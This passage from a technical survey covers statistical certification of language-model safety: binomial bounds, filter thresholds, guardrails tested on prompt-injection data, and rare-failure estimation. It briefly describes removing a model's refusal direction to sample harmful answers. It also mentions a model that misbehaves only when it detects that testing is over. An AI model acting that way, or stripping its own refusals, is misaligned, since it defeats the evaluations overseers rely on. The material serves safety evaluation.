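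The conservative bound is needed because the test data also trains the classifier, which could make it look more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues therefore add a margin ξ around each classifier score. A harmful test answer counts as passed if any score within ξ of its own would pass, and a harmless one counts as passed only if every score within ξ would. If 2 of 10,000 harmful answers pass and 8 more score within ξ of passing, the estimated error rate rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

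The proof assumes that similar inputs get similar scores and that the test data densely covers the space of inputs. Dense coverage of text requires a very large amount of data. In the theorem of Kim and colleagues, the data needed to guarantee a given error rate grows as the inverse of that rate raised to twice the number of input dimensions. Halving the error rate therefore multiplies the data needed by four for every dimension, or by about a million for ten dimensions and about 10³⁰⁸ for a prompt represented by 512 numbers. In the language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues set ξ by a simple rule, in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so the results don't show that the proof's assumptions held.

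The framework did best in a simulation, where labeled data is easy to produce. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and ten million labeled examples were available. Under very strict limits, the robot had 3 collisions in ten million actions with the framework, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 with a standard Lagrange multiplier method at equivalent levels of performance.

The text experiment used OPT-1.3B, a small model already trained in the style of Safe RLHF, with a 350-million-parameter classifier and 688,908 labeled answers. The measured rate of harmful answers stayed below the chosen limits, and the system gave more helpful answers than the original model at the same level of safety. The system took only 18% longer to run, not counting a one-time pass over the test data. It beat a simple filter that trained the same small part of the classifier in the ordinary way, but was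 only competitive with a filter whose classifier had been fully retrained.

The evidence that the limits hold is thin. The run used for timing covered 800 prompts. Even if a test of that size found no harmful answers, it would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 0.37%, while the classifier was trained for a limit of 0.1%. The Safe RLHF cost model both labeled the internal test data and scored the final answers, so any kind of harm it fails to detect would be missing from both the bound and the results.

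## Certifying a system from test results

A developer can certify a finished assistant by testing it, however complicated its training was. The developer first freezes the assistant, leaving its weights, instructions and filters unchanged, and then draws N prompts independently from the traffic that the certificate will cover. The assistant answers each prompt once, and a judge counts the violations. If there are k of them, the violation probability is at most the largest ε for which

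Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≥ β, summed from i = 0 to k,

with confidence 1 − β. The left-hand side is the probability that an assistant with violation probability ε would produce k violations or fewer. For any larger ε, so good a result would have a probability below β. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution itself, not an approximation, so it holds for any number of tests.

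The same sum appears in the scenario theorem, where it grows with the number of decision variables because the designer uses the data to choose the design. Here the developer fixes the assistant before drawing any test data, so the number of weights doesn't matter and nothing has to be convex. Geng and Xie note that this bound can evaluate a solution from any method, while the after-the-fact scenario bound covers only solutions of the scenario approach. For a model with eight billion weights and a 1% limit, the simple scenario formula required about 1.6 trillion scenarios, while the binomial bound requires 299 tests without a violation.

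### How many tests

When N tests produce no violations, the bound simplifies to 1 − β^(1/N), which is roughly 3/N at 95% confidence. Each violation raises the number of tests required, which the table gives at 95% confidence.

| Violations found | Tests to show ε = 1% | Tests to show ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6.3 million |
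| 5 | 1,049 | 10.5 million |

Extra confidence is cheap. Raising it from 95% to 99.9999% increases the first entry from 299 to 1,375.

A good assistant often fails the smallest possible test. If its true violation probability is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 prompts without a violation. A test of 2,000 prompts can allow up to 12 violations and still show a rate below 1%, and the same assistant would pass it 79% of the time.

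The developer has to choose N before testing starts. Suppose the developer finds one violation in 299 tests and runs another 174 to reach the 473 that the table requires. An assistant with a violation probability of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Each test also needs its own prompt. If a tester draws 30 prompts and samples ten answers to each, the 300 results aren't independent. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. Then there is a 74% chance that the tester draws none of the harmful prompts and sees 300 harmless answers.

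### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to three of the 299 test prompts. The developer trains it to handle those three and runs all 299 again. The second run has no violations, but it doesn't certify the assistant, because the developer fixed exactly the prompts that had failed. The assistant may be as unsafe as before on every other prompt.

Using fresh prompts after each fix removes this problem, but each retest is another chance to pass by luck. An assistant with a violation probability of 1% passes a 299-prompt test 5% of the time. If the developer makes 20 changes that don't help, and retests on fresh prompts after each, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. A developer who tests 20 models and releases the best one has a similar problem.

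The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which applies the union bound again by dividing β by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each needs a confidence of 99.75%, which takes 597 tests without a violation instead of 299. With 1,000 candidates, each would need 986. The candidates can share one set of prompts if the developer built them all without seeing any results from it.

A developer who doesn't know how many fixes they will need can give round j a share 6/(π²j²) of β and draw fresh prompts for each round. The shares add up to at most 1, however many rounds there are. At an overall confidence of 95%, the first round needs 348 tests without a violation and the tenth needs 806.

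The developer can even reuse the same hidden prompts if they learn only whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass. Until then every result is "fail", so the developer can't use the results to tailor the next fix to particular prompts. The 597 tests are therefore enough for 20 successive versions. This stops working if the developer sees which prompts failed.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applies both kinds of correction to guardrails, which are filters that block or allow each message. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model given written instructions, and the aim is to find instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while missing at most a set share of attacks. The first method, CPS, generates 20 sets of instructions using training data. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound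 for each set on separate data at 99.5% confidence, so that all 20 bounds hold together with 90% confidence. Among the sets whose bounds meet the limit on missed attacks, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

The second method, CRISP, rewrites the instructions over 20 rounds based on earlier results. To keep the bounds valid, it reveals very little about the protected data. It first computes a bound from the training data and uses the protected data only if that bound meets the limit. If the protected data supports the training figure, CRISP releases only that figure. Otherwise, it releases a rounded estimate. The confidence required rises with the number of different results the search could have received, and the search ends when no usable rounding is left.

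The table shows results on BIPIA, a dataset of attacks hidden in documents and other outside text. In each pair, the first number is the share of test attacks missed and the second is the share of harmless texts allowed.

| Model | Limit on missed attacks | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
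| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |

On this and a smaller dataset, CPS could not certify anything in 4 of 12 settings, while CRISP succeeded in all 12. The difficulty is partly due to a lack of data. The smaller dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, so CPS could certify that a guardrail met a 10% limit only if the guardrail missed at most five of them (3.4%).

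Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each draw with limits of 20% and 30% on missed attacks. CRISP certified a guardrail in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 guardrails stayed within their limits on the test data. On average, they missed 9% of attacks under the 20% limit and 15% under the 30% limit. These results support the method but also suggest that its bounds are quite cautious. However, the limits are far too loose for a guardrail to provide one-in-a-million safety without other safeguards.

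### Setting a filter's threshold

A developer who uses test results to choose a filter's danger-score threshold is again picking among many candidates. But these candidates can be ordered from strict to permissive, and two methods use this order.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that limits the violation probability on average. If k(λ) is the number of test cases in which a harmful answer gets past a filter with threshold λ, the developer picks the most permissive threshold for which

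( k(λ) + 1 ) / (N + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 is an imaginary violation, like the imaginary case in conformal risk training. With 1,000 test cases and a 1% limit, the filter can let through at most nine harmful answers.

The guarantee again has no separate confidence level. Some test sets give too permissive a threshold and others too strict a one, and only the average over them is sure to meet the limit. In the example, the true violation probability would exceed 1% for about 46% of test sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same spread when they used the rule to mark polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

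The rule also requires that a stricter filter never increase the loss. The number of harmful answers that get through meets this condition, but their share of the answers users see can rise. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a stricter filter withholds 500 harmless ones and two harmful ones, the harmful share rises from 1% to 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition for stable procedures, and *LEC* (2025) has a separate rule for the error rate among accepted answers, but both guarantees still hold only on average.

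A developer can also use the method to limit how often a filter interferes with safe answers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) sets a threshold so that the filter interferes with at most a chosen share of them. If the safety score doesn't distinguish safe from harmful answers well, the threshold has to be more lenient, and more harmful answers may get through.

A method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, adds confidence and works even when a stricter filter can increase the loss. It goes as follows:

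1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the test data.
2. For each one, compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few violations if the true rate were above the limit.
3. Certify every threshold whose p-value is at most β divided by the number of candidates.
4. Choose any certified threshold, for example the one that withholds the fewest harmless answers.

The developer can make the final choice with the same data because, with confidence 1 − β, every certified threshold meets the limit.

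For 100 thresholds, step 3 requires at least 757 test cases to show a 1% limit at 95% confidence. The developer can reduce this number by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full β, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most β. With 1,000 test cases, a threshold passes if at most four harmful answers get past the filter, compared with nine under conformal risk control.

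*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses Learn then Test to decide when a compressed model may handle a medical case. If no threshold passes the test, the compressed model handles no cases.

Small test sets limit what any of these methods can show. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), one policy for deciding when Gemma 2 2B should answer made 6 errors of one type in 22 cases (27%). The upper bound on its error rate was 47%, just under the 50% limit. Another policy made 8 errors and failed because its upper bound was 56%.

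A filter may also have to withhold a large share of answers to meet a limit on errors. Suppose a fraction μ of a model's answers are wrong, and at most a fraction ε of the answers shown may be wrong. Even a perfect filter, which withholds only wrong answers, must withhold at least (μ − ε)/(1 − ε) of all answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this formula to models that extract names from text. With a 10% limit, a 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, and a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% must withhold at least 35.6%. By measuring μ first, a developer can avoid trying to certify a system that would have to withhold too many answers to be useful.

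### An average over prompts or a limit for each prompt

A binomial certificate bounds the average violation probability over the distribution of prompts the tester sampled from. A different distribution can have a very different average. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, therefore developed a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. They used it with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives both lower and upper bounds. With 95% confidence, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts they specified. Qwen-VL had at most a 10% chance of giving a safe response in simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain.

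*BEAVER* (2025) drew 300 adversarial prompts for each task and calculated whether the model's risk was too high on each prompt, without relying on sampled answers. For each of five models, it found with 95% confidence that the risk was too high on at least 42% of the adversarial prompts about privacy. Neither study estimates how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer, since the researchers designed the prompt distributions to provoke failures.

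An average error rate can also hide frequent errors in one dangerous part of an output. An assistant that sends an email or makes a payment fills in several fields, and a wrong account number matters more than a clumsy sentence. If account numbers make up 2% of all fields, a 1% limit on errors across all fields would allow half the account numbers to be wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each type of field its own threshold and error limit, and pools the rarest types because they have too little data for separate certificates.

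At its extreme, this approach would set a limit for every prompt. But a prompt that nobody has tested could have any elicitation probability, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each input are generally impossible with finite data. A tester can certify a single prompt by sampling many answers to it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Clopper–Pearson bound. In its example, the same prompt produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0, so a certificate for one prompt also depends on the sampling settings.

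Certifying prompts one by one is slow. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified 50 harmful prompts for each of several configurations of a defense, using a million random samples per prompt. All the configurations together took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each certificate has 99% confidence, but if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 certificates is wrong could be as high as 39%.

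### Chance-constrained inference

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, moves this kind of test into the assistant's normal operation. When a prompt arrives, the system samples answers to it one at a time, and an automatic verifier labels each as valid or not. After n answers, the system computes the observed violation rate and a margin

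rₙ = √( ln( 2 log₂(2n) / β ) / (2n) ).

If the rate plus the margin is at most ε, the system certifies the prompt and returns the next answer it samples. If the rate minus the margin is above ε, it rejects the prompt and declines to answer. It also declines if it reaches a maximum number of samples without deciding. The margin is larger than for a single test of fixed size because the system checks the result after every answer, which gives it many chances to stop on a lucky run.

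Repeated sampling provides a limit on the error rate for each certified prompt, which a certificate for average traffic can't do. It can also help where confidence scores fail. If a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and assigns the same confidence to right and wrong ones, filtering by confidence can't lower the error rate among accepted answers, but repeated sampling can reveal that the rate is too high.

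Mohandas tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B with a violation limit of 40%, 95% confidence and at most 40 samples per prompt. The test used easy questions with well-established answers and hard questions that were underspecified or impossible to answer, such as questions about future events.

| Questions | Certified | Rejected | Undecided | Average samples reported | Fewest samples the formula allows |
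|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.3 | 17 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.7 | 12 on average |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.1 | 7 |

The reported averages for easy and hard questions are impossible under the printed formula. Even if every answer is valid, the margin is 40.7% after 16 answers and 39.5% after 17, so the system needs at least 17 answers to certify a 40% limit. It needs at least seven to reject a prompt, even if every answer is invalid. The reported average for medium questions is possible, since half the prompts need at least 17 answers and the other half at least seven. The experiment may have used a different formula, in which case the paper's proof doesn't cover the experiment's results.

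The test was also less demanding than it looks. After 40 samples the margin is still 26 percentage points, so a prompt with between 6 and 26 violations would be undecided. No prompt was undecided, so the prompts probably had violation rates close to 0% or 100%. The verifier found no violations among the returned answers, but a 40% limit would have allowed many.

### Why the printed bound needs so many samples

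At a limit of 1%, the formula requires about 32,300 valid answers in a row before the system may answer any prompt. The exact binomial bound requires 299. Most of this difference arises because Mohandas bases the margin on Hoeffding's inequality.

If the true violation rate is ε, the probability of seeing no violations in n answers is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound of e^(−2ε²n). For 299 answers and a rate of 1%, the exact probability is 5%, but Hoeffding's bound is 94%. The number of answers needed to bring the result down to β is proportional to 1/ε with the exact formula and 1/ε² with Hoeffding's bound.

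The inequality is loose because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when violations happen half the time. An observed rate then has a standard error of 1/(2√n), so getting it below ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². When violations are rare, their variance is only about ε, so the standard error is about √(ε/n) and a number of samples proportional to 1/ε is enough. Mohandas shows that, for a prompt whose true rate isn't zero, the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between that rate and the limit.

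Kotte describes a sequential test that uses betting instead of Hoeffding's inequality. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each answer that the violation rate is below the limit. For a 1% limit and a bet size of 0.5, a harmless answer multiplies the money by 1.005 and a violation multiplies it by 0.505. If the true rate is 1%, these changes cancel on average, and if it is higher, the tester loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks, so the tester can stop at $20 and certify the limit with 95% confidence. Reaching $20 takes 601 harmless answers if there are no violations, and each violation raises that number by about 137.

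The table compares the number of answers each method needs at 95% confidence if none is a violation.

| Method | ε = 40% | ε = 1% | ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, fixed number of tests | 6 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| Betting, with a bet size of 0.5 | 17 | 601 | 6.0 million |
| Mohandas's formula | 17 | 32,300 | 3.7 trillion |

With a larger bet size of 1, the betting test could certify a 40% limit after nine valid answers. Kotte compared the methods on 716 combinations of models, datasets, scores and limits. At strict limits, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and betting certified 80.

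A better statistical method can't reduce the numbers in the first row. Any test that certifies an assistant after n harmless answers would also certify an assistant whose violation probability is just above ε about (1 − ε)ⁿ of the time. To keep the chance of this error below 5% when ε is one in a million, the test needs about three million answers. A developer can collect that many answers once for a whole assistant, but not for every prompt that arrives.

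## Estimating very rare failures

Some violation limits are far too strict to verify with a binomial test. To show with 95% confidence that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours, the aviation standard for catastrophic failures, a tester would need about three billion failure-free hours of operation. That would take one computer 342,000 years, or a thousand computers running at once 342 years.

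### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical test can establish such rates for software. They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate the decline in failures as programmers find and fix faults. But the faults that remain are the ones that testing triggers least often, so the trend gives little information about how often they will cause a failure. Butler and Finelli found that growth models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

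Running several programs at once does not avoid the need for extremely long tests. Suppose two teams separately write the same flight software, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of failures coincide because both teams misread the same requirement, the rate is a thousand times higher. A tester would need billions of hours to rule this out. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence because neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify it at these rates.

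Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in 1993 using Bayesian statistics. If a tester considers all failure rates equally likely at first, and a system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For a 90% chance, the test must last nine times as long as the period of use. By the same reasoning, a billion harmless test answers would give the assistant only an even chance of getting through its next billion requests, or one year, without a violation. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

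A language model is easier to test than a flight computer because a developer can generate many answers in parallel. If each answer costs a tenth of a cent to generate and judge, the three billion answers needed to test a limit of one violation per billion requests would cost $3 million. But keeping the yearly chance of any violation to 1% requires a limit of about one per 100 billion requests. Testing that limit would cost $300 million, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every update.

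### What engineers rely on instead

Aviation and nuclear engineers mostly calculate very low failure rates from the failure rates of individual parts, using a fault tree. The tree starts with an accident, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a given hour, the chance of losing all three in that hour is one in a billion. Engineers can calculate this without ever observing a total loss, because a few thousand hours of data on each system are enough to estimate that system's failure rate.

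The calculation is wrong if the parts share a cause of failure. In 1989, debris from a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10. To reduce this risk, designers route pipes separately, and nuclear plants often have a backup shutdown system that works on a different principle from the main one.

Software has no parts that wear out at a known rate, so aviation standards regulate how companies develop it. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more reviews and tests the standards require, but they don't convert this effort into a failure rate. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers should measure reliability where they can. He demonstrates that this is possible in at least one meaningful case but considers it unlikely to be practical in every case.

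A language model lacks most of these supports. Its billions of parameters have no individual failure records, and no programmer wrote them to meet a requirement that a reviewer could check. Running two copies of the model adds little protection, because a prompt that defeats one will often defeat the other. A developer can draw a fault tree for the larger system, in which a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and a filter misses it. If the model writes a harmful answer to one in 10,000 requests and the filter misses 1% of those answers, the combined rate is one in a million. But the 1% must be measured on harmful answers that this model writes, and the developer needs a way to collect enough of them.

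### Importance sampling

Importance sampling collects rare failures by drawing from an altered distribution in which they are common, then corrects for the alteration. If p(ξ) is the original probability of a case ξ and q(ξ) is its altered probability, each failure counts with a weight of p(ξ)/q(ξ), and the estimate is

V ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(ξ)/q(ξ) over the failures among n draws.

Suppose failures occur in 10% of the altered draws, and each has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimated failure probability is then one in a million, and about 900 draws make it accurate to within about 10%. Ordinary sampling needs 100 million draws to be as accurate.

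The 100 MW line, with a mean flow of 52.5 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, overloads in one case in a million. If a simulation raises the mean to 100 MW, half the draws are overloads. Each draw is then weighted by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density in the simulation. A flow of 100 MW has a weight of about 1 in 80,000, and a flow of 110 MW has a weight of about 1 in 9 million. About 540 draws give an estimate accurate to within 10%. For a single line with normally distributed flow, the operator could calculate the overload probability from a formula, but importance sampling also works when a violation depends on many lines and generators at once. It still relies on the assumed distribution.

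The method can also give a falsely low answer if the altered distribution rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the system in the first example can also fail in a second way, with probability 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the known failure, but only one altered draw in ten million produces this second failure. A run of 900 draws then has a 0.009% chance of including one. Almost every run will put the total failure probability at about one in a million instead of the true 11 in a million, and the agreement between runs will make that figure look reliable. If a run does include the second failure, that draw has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 11%. The average over all possible runs is correct, but this doesn't help a tester who performs only one.

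### Rare scenarios in power grids and insurance

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of scenarios needed to design a system. In *Importance Sampling Approach to Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow*, Lukashevich, Gorchakov and colleagues (2021) draw only scenarios in which at least one deviation exceeds the safety margin on its limit. If a schedule has at most a 1% chance of violating any limit, it must meet each limit at least 99% of the time. With normally distributed errors, this requires a margin of at least 2.33 standard deviations on each limit. Scenarios in which every deviation is smaller than its margin can't cause a violation, so they can be left out.

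One study scheduled a 118-node grid with 600 scenarios and tested the schedules on 1,000 new cases. The schedules based on importance sampling stayed within every limit 99% of the time, as intended, while those based on ordinary scenarios did so only 47% of the time. The safer schedules cost 0.7% more. However, the ordinary schedules violated limits 53% of the time, which is more than the theory of the scenario approach allows. Even if the operator could choose the output at all 118 nodes, a schedule that satisfies 600 independent scenarios should have an average violation probability of at most 118/601, or about 20%. The experiment probably differed in some way from its description, and the real advantage of importance sampling may be smaller. Both the scenarios and the test cases also assumed normally distributed errors.

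*Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart, 2024) covers losses whose tails follow a power law, as large insurance claims often do. The method finds a set of outcomes that contains every possible violation of any acceptable design, and draws scenarios only from that set. If the set has a probability of 1.5% and the violation limit is 0.1%, a design may fail in up to one fifteenth of the outcomes in the set. Enforcing this looser limit takes far fewer scenarios than enforcing the 0.1% limit directly.

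Heavy tails make such a set easier to find, because it can be much larger than necessary without being much more probable. If the chance of a loss above h is proportional to 1/h, halving h only doubles that chance. If the loss is normally distributed, halving a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations multiplies the chance by almost 9,000.

One example is a reinsurance company that wants the smallest fund that will keep 15 client firms solvent with 99.9% probability. The new method needed about 2,000 scenarios, compared with over 200,000 under an older version of the scenario formula. (The simple formula given earlier would put these numbers at about 800 and 53,000.) In 1,000 repetitions, the designs from both methods always met the limit, and the new method's designs were less conservative. But the new method requires a mathematical description of a set that contains every violation, and nobody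 has one for harmful prompts and answers.

### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough to check the results by brute force. Prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, and the rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution to find tokens for which this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

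The two importance sampling methods oversample prompts that raise the model's score for the chosen token. One method adjusts the probability of each prompt token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that affect the score only in combination. It did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried estimating the probability of failure without searching for failures. Their method records the list of numbers the model computes just before choosing a token, splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. In principle, 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling, which rarely finds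 events this unlikely.

A method that must find failures to estimate their probability can miss failures that are infeasible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a given number, so importance sampling would estimate that number's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives the sensible estimate, 2⁻²⁵⁶. A language model that misbehaves only when its input contains some obscure sign that testing is over could pose the same problem.

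These experiments cover single tokens at temperature zero, while a harmful answer usually involves many tokens and can take many forms. Wu and Hilton suggest having another model judge whether an answer counts as harmful, but they didn't test this.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast risks at a larger scale than they test. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, convert it to a score s = −ln(−ln p), and use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the riskiest prompts approximately follow

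ln(share of prompts that score above s) = a s + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor.

For example, suppose we estimate from a test of 1,000 prompts that one prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its previous value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, 6.5% for the riskiest of a million, and 45% for the riskiest of a billion. Within a year, the assistant in the running example would then probably receive a prompt that produces a harmful answer almost half the time, although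 no test prompt did so more than about once in 10,000 tries.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. To save computation, they mostly used the probability that the model being tested would write one fixed harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling.

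Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error in the riskiest prompt's probability was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

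Forecasting failures across a billion requests from a thousand test prompts means extrapolating by a factor of a million, while these experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand. The line depends on only ten prompts, and the forecast has no error bars. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

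### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. The paper first shows why one answer per prompt isn't enough. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

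The method works as follows:

1. Compare the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing.
2. Partly remove that direction, which makes an unsafe version of the model.
3. Sample answers from the unsafe version, possibly switching back to the original model after the first few tokens.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original sampling procedure, divided by its probability under the altered one.

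Switching back early keeps the answers similar to those of the original model, so the weights vary less. On harmful requests and on tests for flattery and made-up facts, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The reduction in samples is useful but far smaller than the 100,000-fold reduction in the idealized example.

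The comparison also provides little evidence about much rarer answers. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which contain only one harmful answer on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues excluded prompts for which those samples contained none. The method still produced estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too low to check by ordinary sampling. Such an estimate will be too low if the unsafe version never writes some kind of harmful answer that the original model can write.

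Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, generally without changing the meaning. One rewrite raised a request's estimate on Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. On Qwen2.5 7B, a rewrite of another request raised the estimate from zero to 14%. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when users word the same request differently.

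Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they extrapolated to only about twice as many prompts, and both groups contained versions of the same requests because they split the rewrites at random. Their method could still improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues by replacing the fixed harmful text with an estimate that covers all harmful answers.

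### Searching for a lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a proven lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. An answer is a path through a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. The model gives every branch a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that text. If the model has a 0.1% chance of starting with a certain token, then a 5% chance of one continuation and a 20% chance of the next, the path has a probability of one in 100,000. Once a partial answer is harmful, every longer answer that begins with it also counts as harmful. The total probability of the separate harmful paths found so far therefore can't exceed the true probability of harm.

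The tree is too large to search completely, so the algorithm first explores paths that are fairly probable and whose hidden states resemble those of harmful answers. If it chooses paths poorly, the bound is lower but still valid. The bound needs no confidence level because the algorithm adds up exact probabilities instead of counting samples, and more searching can only raise it.

Nazeri and colleagues compared this tree search with the Clopper–Pearson bounds from ordinary sampling, allowing each method about 1,000 generated tokens. For one request about explosives, ordinary sampling of Llama 3.2 3B produced no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search gave lower bounds between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 6 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the sampling settings. For a question about robbing a bank, its lower bound reached 1.3 in a million at a temperature of 0.4, which proves that the probability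 of a harmful answer exceeds a limit of one in a million under those settings. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so those bounds are on the probability that the terms appear, whether or not the answer would help anyone.

In principle, the same search could give an upper bound on the probability of harm by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers. To show that the probability of harm is below one in a million, it would have to find harmless answers that together account for more than 99.9999% of the probability. If the model gives each token in a 128-token answer a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the search would have to cover trillions of such answers.

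### Which results can show safety

Only an upper bound on the violation probability can show that a system meets its violation limit. A lower bound above the limit shows that the system is too dangerous, but a lower bound below it doesn't show that the system is safe, because the true probability could still exceed the limit.

| Method | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson test | Upper and lower bounds, with stated confidence | One prompt or a population of prompts |
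| Wu and Hilton | Estimate | A population of artificial prompts |
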